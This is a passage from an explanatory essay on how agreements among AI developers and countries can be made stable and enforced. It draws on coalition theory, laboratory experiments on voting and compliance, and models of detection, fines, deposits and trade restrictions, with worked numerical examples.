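Whether they should expect four depends on how far ahead everyone looks. If each member considers the departures that its own would set off, a group of eight is stable, because a member that left would start a series of exits that ended at four, and would receive 4 instead of 4.5. Groups of nine and ten are not stable, since a member can leave and expect the rest to settle at eight. Refusing to be the tenth signatory would then be worth 8, so even far-sighted members need a clause that the others will not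 abandon. If the text requires every government to ratify any new agreement, dropping the clause at least takes time.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studied a process in which members can repeatedly sign, cancel and combine agreements. Blocs that have already signed an agreement can join a larger one. If a bloc breaks up, every larger agreement that contains it ends, because one of its signatories no longer exists. An agreement that covers everyone therefore ends if any bloc within it breaks up, much as a single refusal would end it under a clause that required all members. Smaller agreements inside or beside that bloc stay in force. Heitzig proved that an agreement covering all members, once reached, lasts whatever the discount factor, even if a single member can cancel it.

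An agreement that covers the whole group can be hard to reach even when everyone wants one, because members may disagree about which to choose. Each new agreement divides its gains relative to the members' situation when they sign it, so a member with a favourable position in a smaller bloc may hold out for better terms. Patience makes holding out easier because a patient member loses little by waiting. In Maggi and Morelli's model, by contrast, patience leads the losers of a vote to comply. Heitzig showed that full agreement is certain if there are only three members, if the discount factor is low (members are impatient), or if every member prefers every full agreement to every partial one. It is not known whether blocs can otherwise keep forming and dissolving forever. Heitzig's model also allows side payments of any size, which may be unrealistic for competing AI companies.

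### "I will if you will"

Conditional offers can have the same effect as a participation clause without a common text. Suppose each of the ten developers announces that it will comply if the other nine do, and a neutral secretariat activates the largest set of offers whose conditions can all be met, which here is all ten. If one developer withdraws its offer, the conditions of the other nine fail, and it gets 0 instead of 6.5.

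Generous conditions undo this. If nine members offer to comply as long as eight others do, the tenth can stay silent and get 9, because the nine satisfy one another's conditions. However, not everyone has to insist on full participation. Suppose six members will comply if three others do, and four will comply only if all nine others do. If one of the strict members withdraws, the other three strict offers lapse, but the six generous members still comply. The member that withdrew gets 6, less than the 6.5 it gave up. With seven generous members and three strict ones, a strict member could withdraw and get 7. At least four of the ten must therefore insist on full participation, and they must mean it, because a strict member that the others expect to relent has the same effect as a generous one.

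Members can also break conditional offers. Once nine members have begun to comply, the tenth saves 2.5 by going back on its word, so a conditional offer helps only if something holds the member to it when the condition is met. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) examines a setting in which this is possible. It builds on program equilibrium, where each player hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other players' programs. The programs can check one another's conditions before anyone acts, and no player can change its mind afterwards. The paper adds programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program does too.

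An AI company might want something similar for its test results, which it may be willing to show rivals only if it sees theirs. But rivals can't read a management team's decision-making as they could read a program, and management can reverse a decision next month. A deposit that the company forfeits if it reneges would come closer. Laboratory experiments on both conditional offers and participation clauses suggest how far people respond to such terms.

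### What a refusal can undo

Participation clauses and conditional offers both work by changing what a member gets if it refuses. More generally, implementation theory studies which collective choices a group can reach through a procedure, such as a vote or a round of reports, when each member acts in its own interest. Most of this work assumes that members must accept the result, but Jackson and Palfrey (2001), in *Voluntary Implementation*, studied what happens when they can reject it.

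In their static version, every situation has a fallback. As Maskin and Sjöström (2002) describe it in *Implementation Theory*, a survey of the field, any member can veto the outcome of the procedure and enforce the fallback instead. If *x* is the outcome and *a* is the fallback, then *x* survives only if

*u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*) for every member *i*

where *u*ᵢ is the value to member *i*. A majority can still vote for other outcomes, but someone will then veto them.

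In the earlier example of five developers, the payments needed to get everyone to take part depend on what happens if one refuses. If a refusal means that there is no rule, A and B would each need 1.45 to accept level 1, the winner of the majority vote, while C and D would accept without payment. The total would be 2.9. If each developer instead expects the others to keep level 1 without it, A and B would each need 4.05, C would need 3.2 and D would need 2.45, for a total of 13.75. These amounts equal what each would gain by secretly cheating, because openly staying out has the same effect when the others carry on. E gains 26.2 from the rule and could afford either total, but the second is almost five times the first.

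A right of refusal can also prevent outcomes that nobody would want to refuse. In Jackson and Palfrey's example, people trade goods in a market, and the fallback is that everyone keeps what they started with. The outcomes of a competitive market leave nobody worse off than that. Yet Jackson and Palfrey proved that no procedure can guarantee exactly those outcomes, which they define so as to respect the total supply of goods. More generally, procedures often use the threat of a bad outcome to discourage members from misrepresenting what they want, and that threat fails if members can refuse the outcome.

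Renegotiation weakens threats in a similar way. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, characterised the choices that a group can still carry out when members cannot commit themselves to leave the procedure's result alone. Their example has two members and three outcomes, which could be a full safety standard, a diluted one and none at all. The first developer always prefers the full standard to the diluted one, and the diluted one to none. The second has the following preferences:

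- In ordinary times it ranks the diluted standard first, then the full one, then none.
- In exceptional times it ranks no standard first, then the full one, then the diluted one.

The two developers want a procedure that produces the full standard in ordinary times and none in exceptional times. Letting the second developer choose between those outcomes seems to be enough if its choice is final, because in ordinary times it prefers the full standard to none. But if it chooses none in ordinary times, both developers will want to reopen the talks. That does no harm if they would then settle on the full standard, but if they would settle on the diluted one, the second developer will choose none in order to get it. Maskin and Sjöström point out that no other procedure would work in that case either. A participation clause that members are known to drop fails in the same way.

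Jackson and Palfrey's dynamic version is more encouraging. After a veto, the members repeat the same procedure, so a refusal only causes delay and brings no better alternative. If the members discount the future at all, the market outcomes that were out of reach in the static version become achievable.

This is an argument for sending a rejected AI standard back to the same vote rather than to a committee that will weaken it. But the result concerns vetoes that delay the standard for everyone. In the ten-member example, a developer that refuses while the other nine comply receives 9 in every round of delay. A developer that leads the race may also gain from a delay even if nobody complies during it.

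### Six signatories, each probably compliant

A clause can count signatures, but it cannot tell whether the signatories will comply. Suppose that six developers hold the weights of equally dangerous models, and that the public is safe only if all six guard them properly. Each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all six comply is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

There is thus about an even chance that six fairly reliable developers all comply. To raise that chance to 0.9, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.98. Tolerating a single failure to comply would help much more than a small improvement in reliability. The chance that at least five of the six comply is 0.89, and the chance that at least four comply is 0.98.

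Other dangers decline with each developer that complies. Harmful medical advice from chatbots might be one, since a company that follows a testing rule protects its own users whatever other companies do. If six equally large companies would each remove a sixth of the harm by complying, and each complies with probability 0.9, the expected reduction is 90 per cent. One violation leaves a sixth of the harm in place but does not undo the reductions made by the other five.

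The two kinds of danger also give members different reasons to break the rule. When safety depends on all six, nobody can free-ride, because a developer that cheats destroys its own benefit along with everyone else's. But each may hesitate to pay for precautions that another's failure would make useless. A developer that complies has a 0.59 chance that the other five do too, so complying is worthwhile only if it values success at 1.7 times the cost of its precautions or more. If it were certain of the others, the benefit would only have to exceed the cost. When each developer that complies reduces the harm, doubt about the others doesn't change the value of a developer's own effort. But most of that value may go to others, so the developer is still tempted to free-ride. Inspections therefore mainly reassure members in the first case and deter them from cheating in the second.

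The figure of 0.53 depends on each of the six developers' compliance being independent of the others'. If all six would break the rule for the same reason, such as a price war or a change of government, the chance that all comply could be as high as 0.9. If one developer's violation makes its rivals feel free to follow, the rule's ability to tolerate a single failure won't help much.

### A few capable members or many

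Small groups do better in the calculations so far. Four signatories achieve 80 per cent of the possible gain in a group of five but only 4 per cent in a group of 100. Where safety depends on every member complying, a smaller group also has fewer possible failures. If three members each have an independent 0.9 chance of complying, the chance that all three comply is 73 per cent. If only a handful of companies can train the most dangerous models, a standard for those companies covers most of the immediate risk, and adding dozens of signatories that could not cause the harm would only slow the talks.

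LaCroix and Mohseni also recommend small groups. They simulate a population of 100 divided into groups, which they compare to laboratories or university departments. Each group succeeds or fails by its own threshold, and one group's failure does not harm the others. The simulations therefore support building shared norms within many small groups, but they do not show that a small club can protect itself from outside dangers.

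Leaving a capable developer out of the agreement also does not remove the risk it poses. Suppose that two more companies become able to build the same dangerous models as the six signatories. If they stay outside the agreement and each has a one-half chance of taking the right precautions, the chance that all eight are careful is 0.13. If they join and become as reliable as the others, it is 0.43. The chance that all six signatories are careful is higher, at 0.53, but that figure measured overall safety only while no one else could build the models. A small group therefore has to admit new members as the technology spreads, including some that would rather stay outside.

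Broad membership has advantages even before that happens. Every additional member helps when harm falls as more comply, and a standard that covers most of the market leaves customers fewer alternatives outside it. A larger group can also threaten outsiders with greater trade losses, although Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

Barrett recommended separate but linked climate agreements on individual gases instead of a single treaty. AI standards could follow the same approach. The few developers with the most dangerous model weights could sign a strict security agreement that takes effect only when all of them have joined, while a much larger group could agree on tests or accident reporting. A company that refused the strict agreement could still join the broader one, and its refusal would not stop everyone else from testing their models.

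## What experiments show about voting and compliance

In the models so far, a member breaks a rule whenever it gains by doing so, regardless of how it voted. Experimental economists test such predictions on small groups of people who play for real money. Many use a public goods game, in which each player receives points and can keep them or put them into a common pot. A point in the pot is worth more than one point to the group but less than one to the player who gave it, so each player is tempted to free-ride.

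Players usually give something even without a rule, so the models underestimate people's willingness to give. It is harder to establish whether a vote makes people give more, because those who vote for a rule may be the ones who would have followed it anyway.

### A fine too small to deter

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied rules backed by a "mild" fine, one so low that breaking the rule still pays. Imposing such a rule did not achieve compliance, but people complied much more when they had chosen the rule themselves. The results described here come from the working paper, Tyran and Feld (2002), *Why People Obey the Law*.

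The subjects were 102 students at the University of St. Gallen, in groups of three. Each had 20 points, and every point put in the pot returned half a point to each member of the group. The rule required each player to give all 20. A player who gave nothing kept 20 points and lost 10 from the pot, a gain of 10 whatever the others did. A mild fine of 4 points reduced that gain to 6, and a severe fine of 14 turned it into a loss of 4. The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 students, while the other 60 decided by majority vote.

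| | Average contribution when imposed | Average contribution after a vote |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 30% | 22% where the group rejected the mild fine, 15% where it rejected the severe one |
| Mild fine | 38% | 64% where the group accepted it |
| Severe fine | 93% | 96% where the group accepted it |

The severe fine worked equally well with or without a vote. Under the mild fine, 36 per cent of the students gave all 20 points when the experimenters imposed the rule, and 58 per cent did when their group voted for it. The students played each version once, anonymously, and learned the results only at the end, so they could not have been protecting a reputation or avoiding retaliation.

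Tyran and Feld's explanation is that a yes vote raises expectations. Students expected the other two to give about 25 per cent of their points if neither had voted for the fine, and about 95 per cent if both had. Students who expected more from the others also gave more themselves, a pattern known as conditional cooperation. However, their expectations were too high. In groups that accepted the mild fine, those who had voted for it gave only 62 per cent on average. A vote for a rule therefore seems to be some evidence of the voter's intentions, but weaker evidence than other people assume.

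The same mechanism can work in reverse. Groups that rejected a proposal then contributed less than groups that had never voted, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. A failed vote on an AI standard might similarly convince developers that their rivals have no interest in safety.

The main comparison, between 64 and 38 per cent, is also less reliable than it looks, because only 12 groups accepted the mild fine and the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

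### Separating the vote from the voters

A group that votes for a rule may contain more cooperative people than one that doesn't. Tyran and Feld checked for this by comparing people who had voted the same way, and found that both supporters and opponents gave far more when the fine passed. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, controlled for it by having a computer override some of the votes at random.

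Researchers recruited 276 students at Brown University and put them in groups of four. In each round, a student played with one other member of the group and chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector got 60. After ten rounds, cooperation had fallen to 7 per cent. Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's payoff from 60 points to 48. The computer either followed the majority or ignored the votes and decided at random whether to introduce the fine, and the students learned which had happened.

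This made it possible to compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if the vote had imposed it and 58 per cent if the computer had. When there was no fine, whether the vote or the computer had rejected it made no difference to these students' cooperation.

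Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attributed 66 per cent of this difference to the fine itself, 26 per cent to the added effect of the group having chosen it, and 8 per cent to differences between the voters.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the result. Even with the fine, a student earned more by cooperating only if the partner was at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate. In groups that had chosen the fine, 72 per cent of students cooperated. At that rate, a cooperator could expect about 39 points and a defector about 46.

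Immediately after the vote, however, students who had voted against the fine were no more likely to cooperate if the majority had imposed it (41 per cent) than if the computer had (42 per cent). This is discouraging for majority rule, which in Maggi and Morelli's model depends on the compliance of outvoted members. A few rounds later, these students did cooperate more in groups that had chosen the fine, partly because they had met more cooperative partners, but the effect faded before the end.

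Tyran and Feld's outvoted students cooperated more, giving 68 per cent. This may be because they were in groups of three, so when they chose how much to give, they knew that both other members had voted yes. Dal Bó and colleagues didn't reveal the vote count. If so, publishing a lopsided result could help persuade the losing side to comply.

But Dal Bó and colleagues concluded from a further experiment with 148 students that information about the votes accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. They told everyone whether at least two of the four members had supported the fine. Among supporters who knew this but had the fine imposed by the computer, 62.5 per cent cooperated, still well below 82 per cent. This comparison is weaker than the random override in the original experiment because it is between students who took part in 2006 and others who took part in 2009.

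There are two other reasons for caution. Among supporters of the fine, the whole effect came from those with lower scores in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Of those with above-median scores, 77 per cent cooperated when the vote decided and 76 per cent when the computer did. These subgroups are small, but a company that has analysts work out the most profitable response may behave more like the high scorers. *The Democracy Effect* reanalysed the data with a different statistical method and confirmed the original result, but it found no such effect in an experiment where people did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore matter mainly when people's earnings depend on one another, as they would under a safety standard.

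Nearly half of the Brown students voted against the fine, even though it made full cooperation an equilibrium. Supporters tended to have higher mathematics scores. Dal Bó later reviewed experiments on democratic institutions and reported further evidence that support for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand their situation.

### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

A majority vote in these experiments bound the whole group, but Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let people stay outside. Their 164 subjects, at the University of Amsterdam, played in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In about half of the groups, each player first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to give all 20 of their points to the pot. The willing players learned how many they were, and the organisation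 went ahead only if they all agreed. Outsiders could give any amount. The other groups played without the option of forming an organisation.

In one version of the experiment, each point in the pot paid 0.4 points to every player. If nobody contributed, each player had 20 points. If three players formed an organisation, each member would get 23.3 points after sharing a small running cost, while the outsider, who contributed nothing, would get 44. If all four joined, each would get 31.5. Three is the smallest number of members who would do better than with no organisation, so the theory of stable coalitions predicts that three players will join and the fourth will free-ride. In a more productive version, where each point paid 0.65, the predicted size was two.

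The players rarely formed organisations of the predicted size. When too few of them were willing to join, the others usually gave up a profitable agreement.

| Players willing to join | Went ahead when a point paid 0.4 | Went ahead when a point paid 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

In the less productive version, 83 per cent of the organisations that formed included all four players, compared with 68 per cent in the more productive one. These full organisations became more common as players gained experience. In the last five rounds, groups in which all four players were willing to join formed the organisation at least 90 per cent of the time in both versions.

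Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness. They argue that players dislike earning less than a free-rider so much that they would rather forgo the gain. This also fits with players accepting three-member organisations more often in the more productive version, where they lose more by refusing.

Hard bargaining would produce much the same pattern as resentment of free-riders. The same four people met in every round, so refusing in one round might persuade the fourth to join in a later one. In the less productive version, a player who turned down an organisation of three gave up 3.3 points, assuming that nobody contributed without one, and stood to gain 8.2 in every later round if the fourth joined. If players were bargaining, refusals would also be rarer in the more productive version, because the immediate sacrifice is larger. The distinction matters for AI standards because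 a company is less likely than a student to resent a free-rider, but may well bargain hard.

Either motive can make a minimum participation clause credible. In the earlier example of ten developers, a clause requiring all ten failed if the last one expected the others to waive the requirement. Here, three players usually did abandon the agreement when the fourth stayed out. At the rates in the table, and again assuming that nobody contributes when an agreement fails, a player in the less productive version whose three partners were willing to join could expect about 28 points by joining them and about 25.5 by holding out.

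But the players' firmness also meant that no organisation formed in 57 per cent of rounds in the less productive version and about 40 per cent in the other. The option to form one still raised average contributions in the less productive version from 5.0 to 10.6 points. In the more productive version, they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be chance. When talks failed in this version, players gave 8.5 points on average, less than players who had never had the option. Failed talks may have made players less willing to contribute, or the groups whose talks failed may have been less cooperative to begin with.

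The experiment provides more evidence about participation than about compliance, because the software made members contribute. In an additional test with 52 subjects, members could break the rule but faced an effective fine for doing so. These subjects took longer to learn the game but otherwise behaved much like the others.

### One level for everyone

Decisions about AI safety can affect people outside the group that makes them. Experimenters have studied a similar problem with games in which each group can leave something for the next. In the version used in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, three players receive €10 each. Their own group gains nothing from the money they give up, but if they give up less than €15 in total, all later groups earn nothing.

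Suppose two players are willing to give €5 each and the third will give nothing. If each decides alone, they give €10 in total and the later groups lose everything. If they vote and the median proposal binds all three, each gives €5 and the total reaches €15. If the vote binds only the two willing players, the total is €10 again and the later groups still lose everything. The two would have to give €7.50 each to make up for the third.

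Hauser and colleagues tested a voting mechanism in a game of this kind, played online by members of the general public. According to *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, they found that voting could protect the resource by restraining defectors when most players were prosocial. That condition matters because, in the three-player example, two selfish players would set the median at zero and stop the third from giving anything.

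People might also behave less morally when voting than when deciding alone, because they can share the blame with the group. *Voting and (im)moral behavior* tested for this effect. In one study, groups of five could take money for themselves from a donation to charity. The paper's first two studies found no evidence that people behave less morally when a vote decides the outcome.

In a median vote of this kind, the experimenters carry out the result, so players, as in Weitzman's assembly, cannot depart from the common level they choose. The value of a median vote on AI safety would depend on having some other way to carry out the result.

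### A race without a rule

None of these experiments concerned AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played companies developing a technology. They competed in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were level.

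A winner, or a player who tied for first place, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The average payoffs from following one policy throughout the race show how the maximum changed the game:

| Player's choice and opponent's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
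|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum was 10 per cent, two players did slightly better if both were always Unsafe than if both were always Safe, so they had no reason to want a safety rule. At 60 and 90 per cent, they would have done much better by agreeing to be Safe, but the agreement would have been fragile because a single Unsafe choice was enough to win. In a nine-round race at 90 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did could expect about 99 points instead of 59.

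Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results about competition come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data, so they need confirmation.

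The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponent's last choice. When the race was level and a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. This looks like conditional cooperation in reverse and suggests one visible violation of a safety standard could lead to others. However, each player's choices influenced the opponent's, so Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating the pattern as causal.

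The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one full statistical model (p = 0.048) and by about a fifth in another (p = 0.113). The two models differed only in whether they accounted for the player's first choice. But when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice.

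Under the game's rules, a player who was behind had chosen Unsafe less often than the opponent. This is partly why it is hard to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being a more cautious person.

The players could not vote on a rule or make commitments, so the experiment measures the temptation that a standard would have to overcome. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown. Dal Bó and colleagues' design would suit such an extension well. Pairs or larger groups could vote on a fine for Unsafe choices, with a computer sometimes overriding the vote. The results would show whether players still follow a rule they chose once one of them falls behind.

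### From students to companies

The laboratory groups had three to five members, which is close to the number of companies that can train the most capable models. Dal Bó and colleagues thought their results might apply to small settings such as villages, firms and academic departments, but were unsure whether they extended to states.

Only a few people decide how a company votes. Its chief executive might support a standard, but hundreds of employees then have to carry it out under a budget that someone else controls. In the Brown experiment, the extra cooperation came from the individuals who had voted for the fine. There is little reason to expect it from an engineer who had no vote, or from a new government that inherits its predecessor's promise. A developer might recover some of the effect by involving its staff in the decision, although none of these experiments tested that.

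The stakes in the experiments were also much smaller. The St. Gallen students earned about $16 on average and the Brown students about $25. Giving up a few dollars for a shared rule is easier than giving up a lead in a market worth billions. Directors also have duties to shareholders, who might object to a sacrifice that a student is free to make. But the potential harm from AI is far greater than anything in a laboratory, and a company that could lose its whole business in an accident has a selfish reason to be careful that the students lacked.

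Anonymity probably made the students less cooperative than companies would be in public. Developers deal with one another for years and have customers, employees and regulators who may punish a broken promise. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) studied mild fines when people could also punish one another. The fines partly displaced this informal punishment, but compliance was still higher than without fines, and enforcement cost less. A modest formal penalty for AI developers could therefore be worthwhile even if it made rivals and customers less inclined to punish violations. However, reputation only discourages violations that outsiders can see, and much of what matters for AI safety happens inside the company.

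Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the voting experiments but harder to interpret. Tyran and Feld cite a study by Bardhan of 48 irrigation systems in southern India. Where farmers said that most of them had helped make the rules, they thought better of their neighbours' compliance, and the canals were in better condition. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a finding by Frey that tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. In both cases, cooperative communities may be more inclined to govern themselves. The experiment at Brown avoided this problem by overriding votes at random.

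The largest difference is that the experimenters always caught violators. Giving nothing saved a student 10 points, so Tyran and Feld's severe fine of 14 points would deter a self-interested student only if the chance of detection were above 71 per cent. Below that, the severe fine would deter no better than a mild one, and compliance would depend on the goodwill that a vote seems to create. That goodwill depended on what students expected the others to do, and they never had to maintain it through months of rumours that a rival was secretly cheating.

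## How agreements detect and punish violations

Outside the laboratory, a developer that skips a safety test takes a gamble. Suppose it gains *g* by cheating once, the others find out with probability *p*, and it then suffers a penalty *F*. A self-interested developer complies if

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

The penalty for a violation can be a fine or the end of the agreement. C, the median of the five developers, gains 3.2 by cheating once and loses 2.2 in every later period if the others then abandon the rule. When detection is certain, that threat is enough to deter C at a discount factor of 0.59. When the others notice only half of all violations, C's expected loss is halved, and its discount factor must be at least 0.74. At that detection rate, a fine alone would have to be at least 6.4, twice C's gain, to deter it.

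Slow detection also makes compliance harder to sustain. If the others always discover cheating but take two periods to do so, C collects 3.2 in both periods before it loses anything, so it complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.77.

### Fines that hit the innocent

Inspectors also make mistakes. An auditor might misread a log, or a faulty test might fail a safe model. If an honest developer has a probability *q* of paying the fine, cheating raises its risk only by *p* − *q*, so deterrence requires

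(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *g*

An honest developer also loses *q* × *F* on average, and it will not join if this loss exceeds the rule's value to it. The rule is worth 2.2 per period to C, assuming the rule would fail without C. The table shows what C's temptation of 3.2 implies when honest members face a 5 per cent risk of a mistaken fine.

| Chance of detection | Discount factor needed if the rule collapses (no mistakes) | Fine needed with no mistakes | Fine needed with 5% mistakes | Honest member's average loss from mistakes |
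|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 12.8 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 32 | 64 | 3.20 |

At that rate of mistakes, C would join only if the fine were at most 44. When inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine well below that is enough to deter C from cheating. When they catch only a tenth, the fine must be at least 64, so any fine large enough to deter C from cheating would also keep it from joining. A larger fine always costs honest members more, so better detection saves them money by making a smaller fine sufficient.

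False accusations do more harm if a single one ends the agreement. Suppose five developers all comply, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being falsely accused in any period. The chance of at least one false accusation is then 23 per cent per period, and the agreement would last between four and five periods on average even though nobody had broken it.

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, used a public goods game with fines for free-riding to test the effects of punishing people who had contributed fully and of letting free-riders escape. The two errors did equal damage to cooperation. The formula predicts this, since a one-point rise in *q* weakens deterrence exactly as much as a one-point fall in *p*. But when the subjects could choose which error to prevent, they preferred to protect the innocent and let some free-riders go. Anyone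 who intends to comply has a selfish reason to prefer this, and developers deciding whether to join a standard may well have the same preference.

### What better detection costs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other finds out in time, both resume the race and the cheater gets 1. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a cheater can then expect no more than the 2.5 it would get from pausing.

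The countries have to pay for the monitoring, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. At the start, a 32 per cent chance of detection costs each country 0.86. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the beginning would need less than six after two years. Inspectors then have less time to find it and must look harder, which raises the cost to 1.8 per country by month 24. In this example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to a pause. They would also not agree if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because it could then catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

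These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, but deterrence is a weak standard in general. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start and cost more than three times what either country would pay.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but he notes Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An AI company might similarly fear that inspectors would reveal its methods to a rival. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic analysis of the race to build artificial general intelligence, verification slows the race during development but makes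 the final stage less stable. Inspectors must also know where to look, so Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat finding computing capacity outside the agreed controls as a separate task.

### Money held in advance

A government or a powerful company may refuse to pay a fine. McEvoy (2025) argues that penalties in environmental treaties must be large enough to deter violations and credible enough that countries expect to face them. He recommends deposits, which members pay before they have a chance to cheat.

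Gerber and Wichardt's *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* describes a simple deposit scheme. Every member first pays a deposit. If all of them do, each gets its deposit back when it contributes its share. If anyone refuses, those who paid get a refund and there is no agreement. In the five-developer example, if detection were certain, a deposit of 3.2 would be enough to hold C to the rule. A and B, which are more tempted to break it, would need to deposit 4.05 each.

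The deposit works like a participation clause that requires all members to join, because one refusal cancels the whole arrangement. A and B would still refuse unless E paid them. Once they had paid their deposits, though, they would lose at least as much by cheating as they gained, which E's payment alone could not ensure.

In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a similar mechanism in the laboratory, using an agreement that took effect once enough people had joined. Experiments suggest that refundable deposits can raise contributions even when people are unsure how much they will benefit.

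The terms for refunding a deposit determine who bears the burden of proof. If a developer gets its deposit back unless someone proves a violation, poor detection weakens the deposit as much as it weakens a fine. If the developer must prove that it complied, even an undetected violator loses its deposit, but so does an honest developer with incomplete records.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could reassure rivals that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI against them by posting a deposit that it would forfeit for breaking its word. It is unclear when the holder should return the money, since a government could wait for its refund and then break its commitment. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a country with overwhelming power might simply take the deposit back. Patell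 and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. A country could house them abroad and keep using them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. They regard the idea as speculative. Applying it to a safety standard would also require companies to trust the host with their most valuable equipment.

Members also have to pay for enforcement. In the earlier example of ten developers, four signatories each gained 0.5. If each had to contribute 1 towards inspections, the agreement would need five signatories instead of four. In theory this is an improvement, because five developers would comply. But in experiments by McEvoy (2008), contributions to the public good fell when members could break their commitments and had to finance enforcement themselves. He attributed the fall to the larger number of members required and to a good deal of cheating. Contributions rose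 significantly when the agreement required everyone to join.

Penalties for members can also make staying outside more attractive. In the experiment reported in *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, subjects could free-ride either by not joining an agreement or by joining and not complying. Enforcing compliance did not improve compliance unless participation was enforced as well. Fines and deposits apply only to those who sign, so an agreement needs some other way to discourage staying outside.

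### Losing markets and partners

Members can punish outsiders and violators through trade restrictions, refusing to buy from them or sell to them, without having to collect any money. If the other four developers keep level 1, A gains 4.05 per period by staying out. Restrictions that reduced A's payoff by more than that would make it join, but A would still be 1.45 worse off than if the rule had never existed. Trade restrictions can therefore force a developer to join an agreement that harms it, which deposits cannot do. This makes them powerful and helps explain Barrett's doubts about their legitimacy.

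Members can also lose benefits that only the group provides. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an organisation that arranges deals in which AI companies share computing power, data or research. It would charge a fee for each deal, known as a Pigouvian tax, set to match the harm done by speeding up AI development. The fees would fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Companies that bypassed the organisation would lose access to later deals.

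Suppose one deal per period is worth 10 to a company and its share of the fee is 2. If the company goes around the organisation, it saves at most 2 once and loses 8 in every later period, so a discount factor of 0.2 is enough to deter it, or 0.33 if the organisation notices only half of such deals. The threat of losing future deals could also support a safety standard. If C would also lose deals worth 2 per period for breaking the safety rule, the discount factor it needs to comply would fall from 0.59 to 0.43.

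Kapelko's proposal assumes that companies cannot easily make these deals by themselves, but two companies that have worked together before may find it much easier. The proposal also depends on which research the money funds. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, and Kapelko shows that above a certain share of such research, no number of extra deals would let safety catch up. Excluding a violator also hurts the remaining companies, because fewer pairs are left to make deals. Expelling one of five companies, for example, reduces the number of possible pairs from ten to six.

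### Auditors with nothing to find

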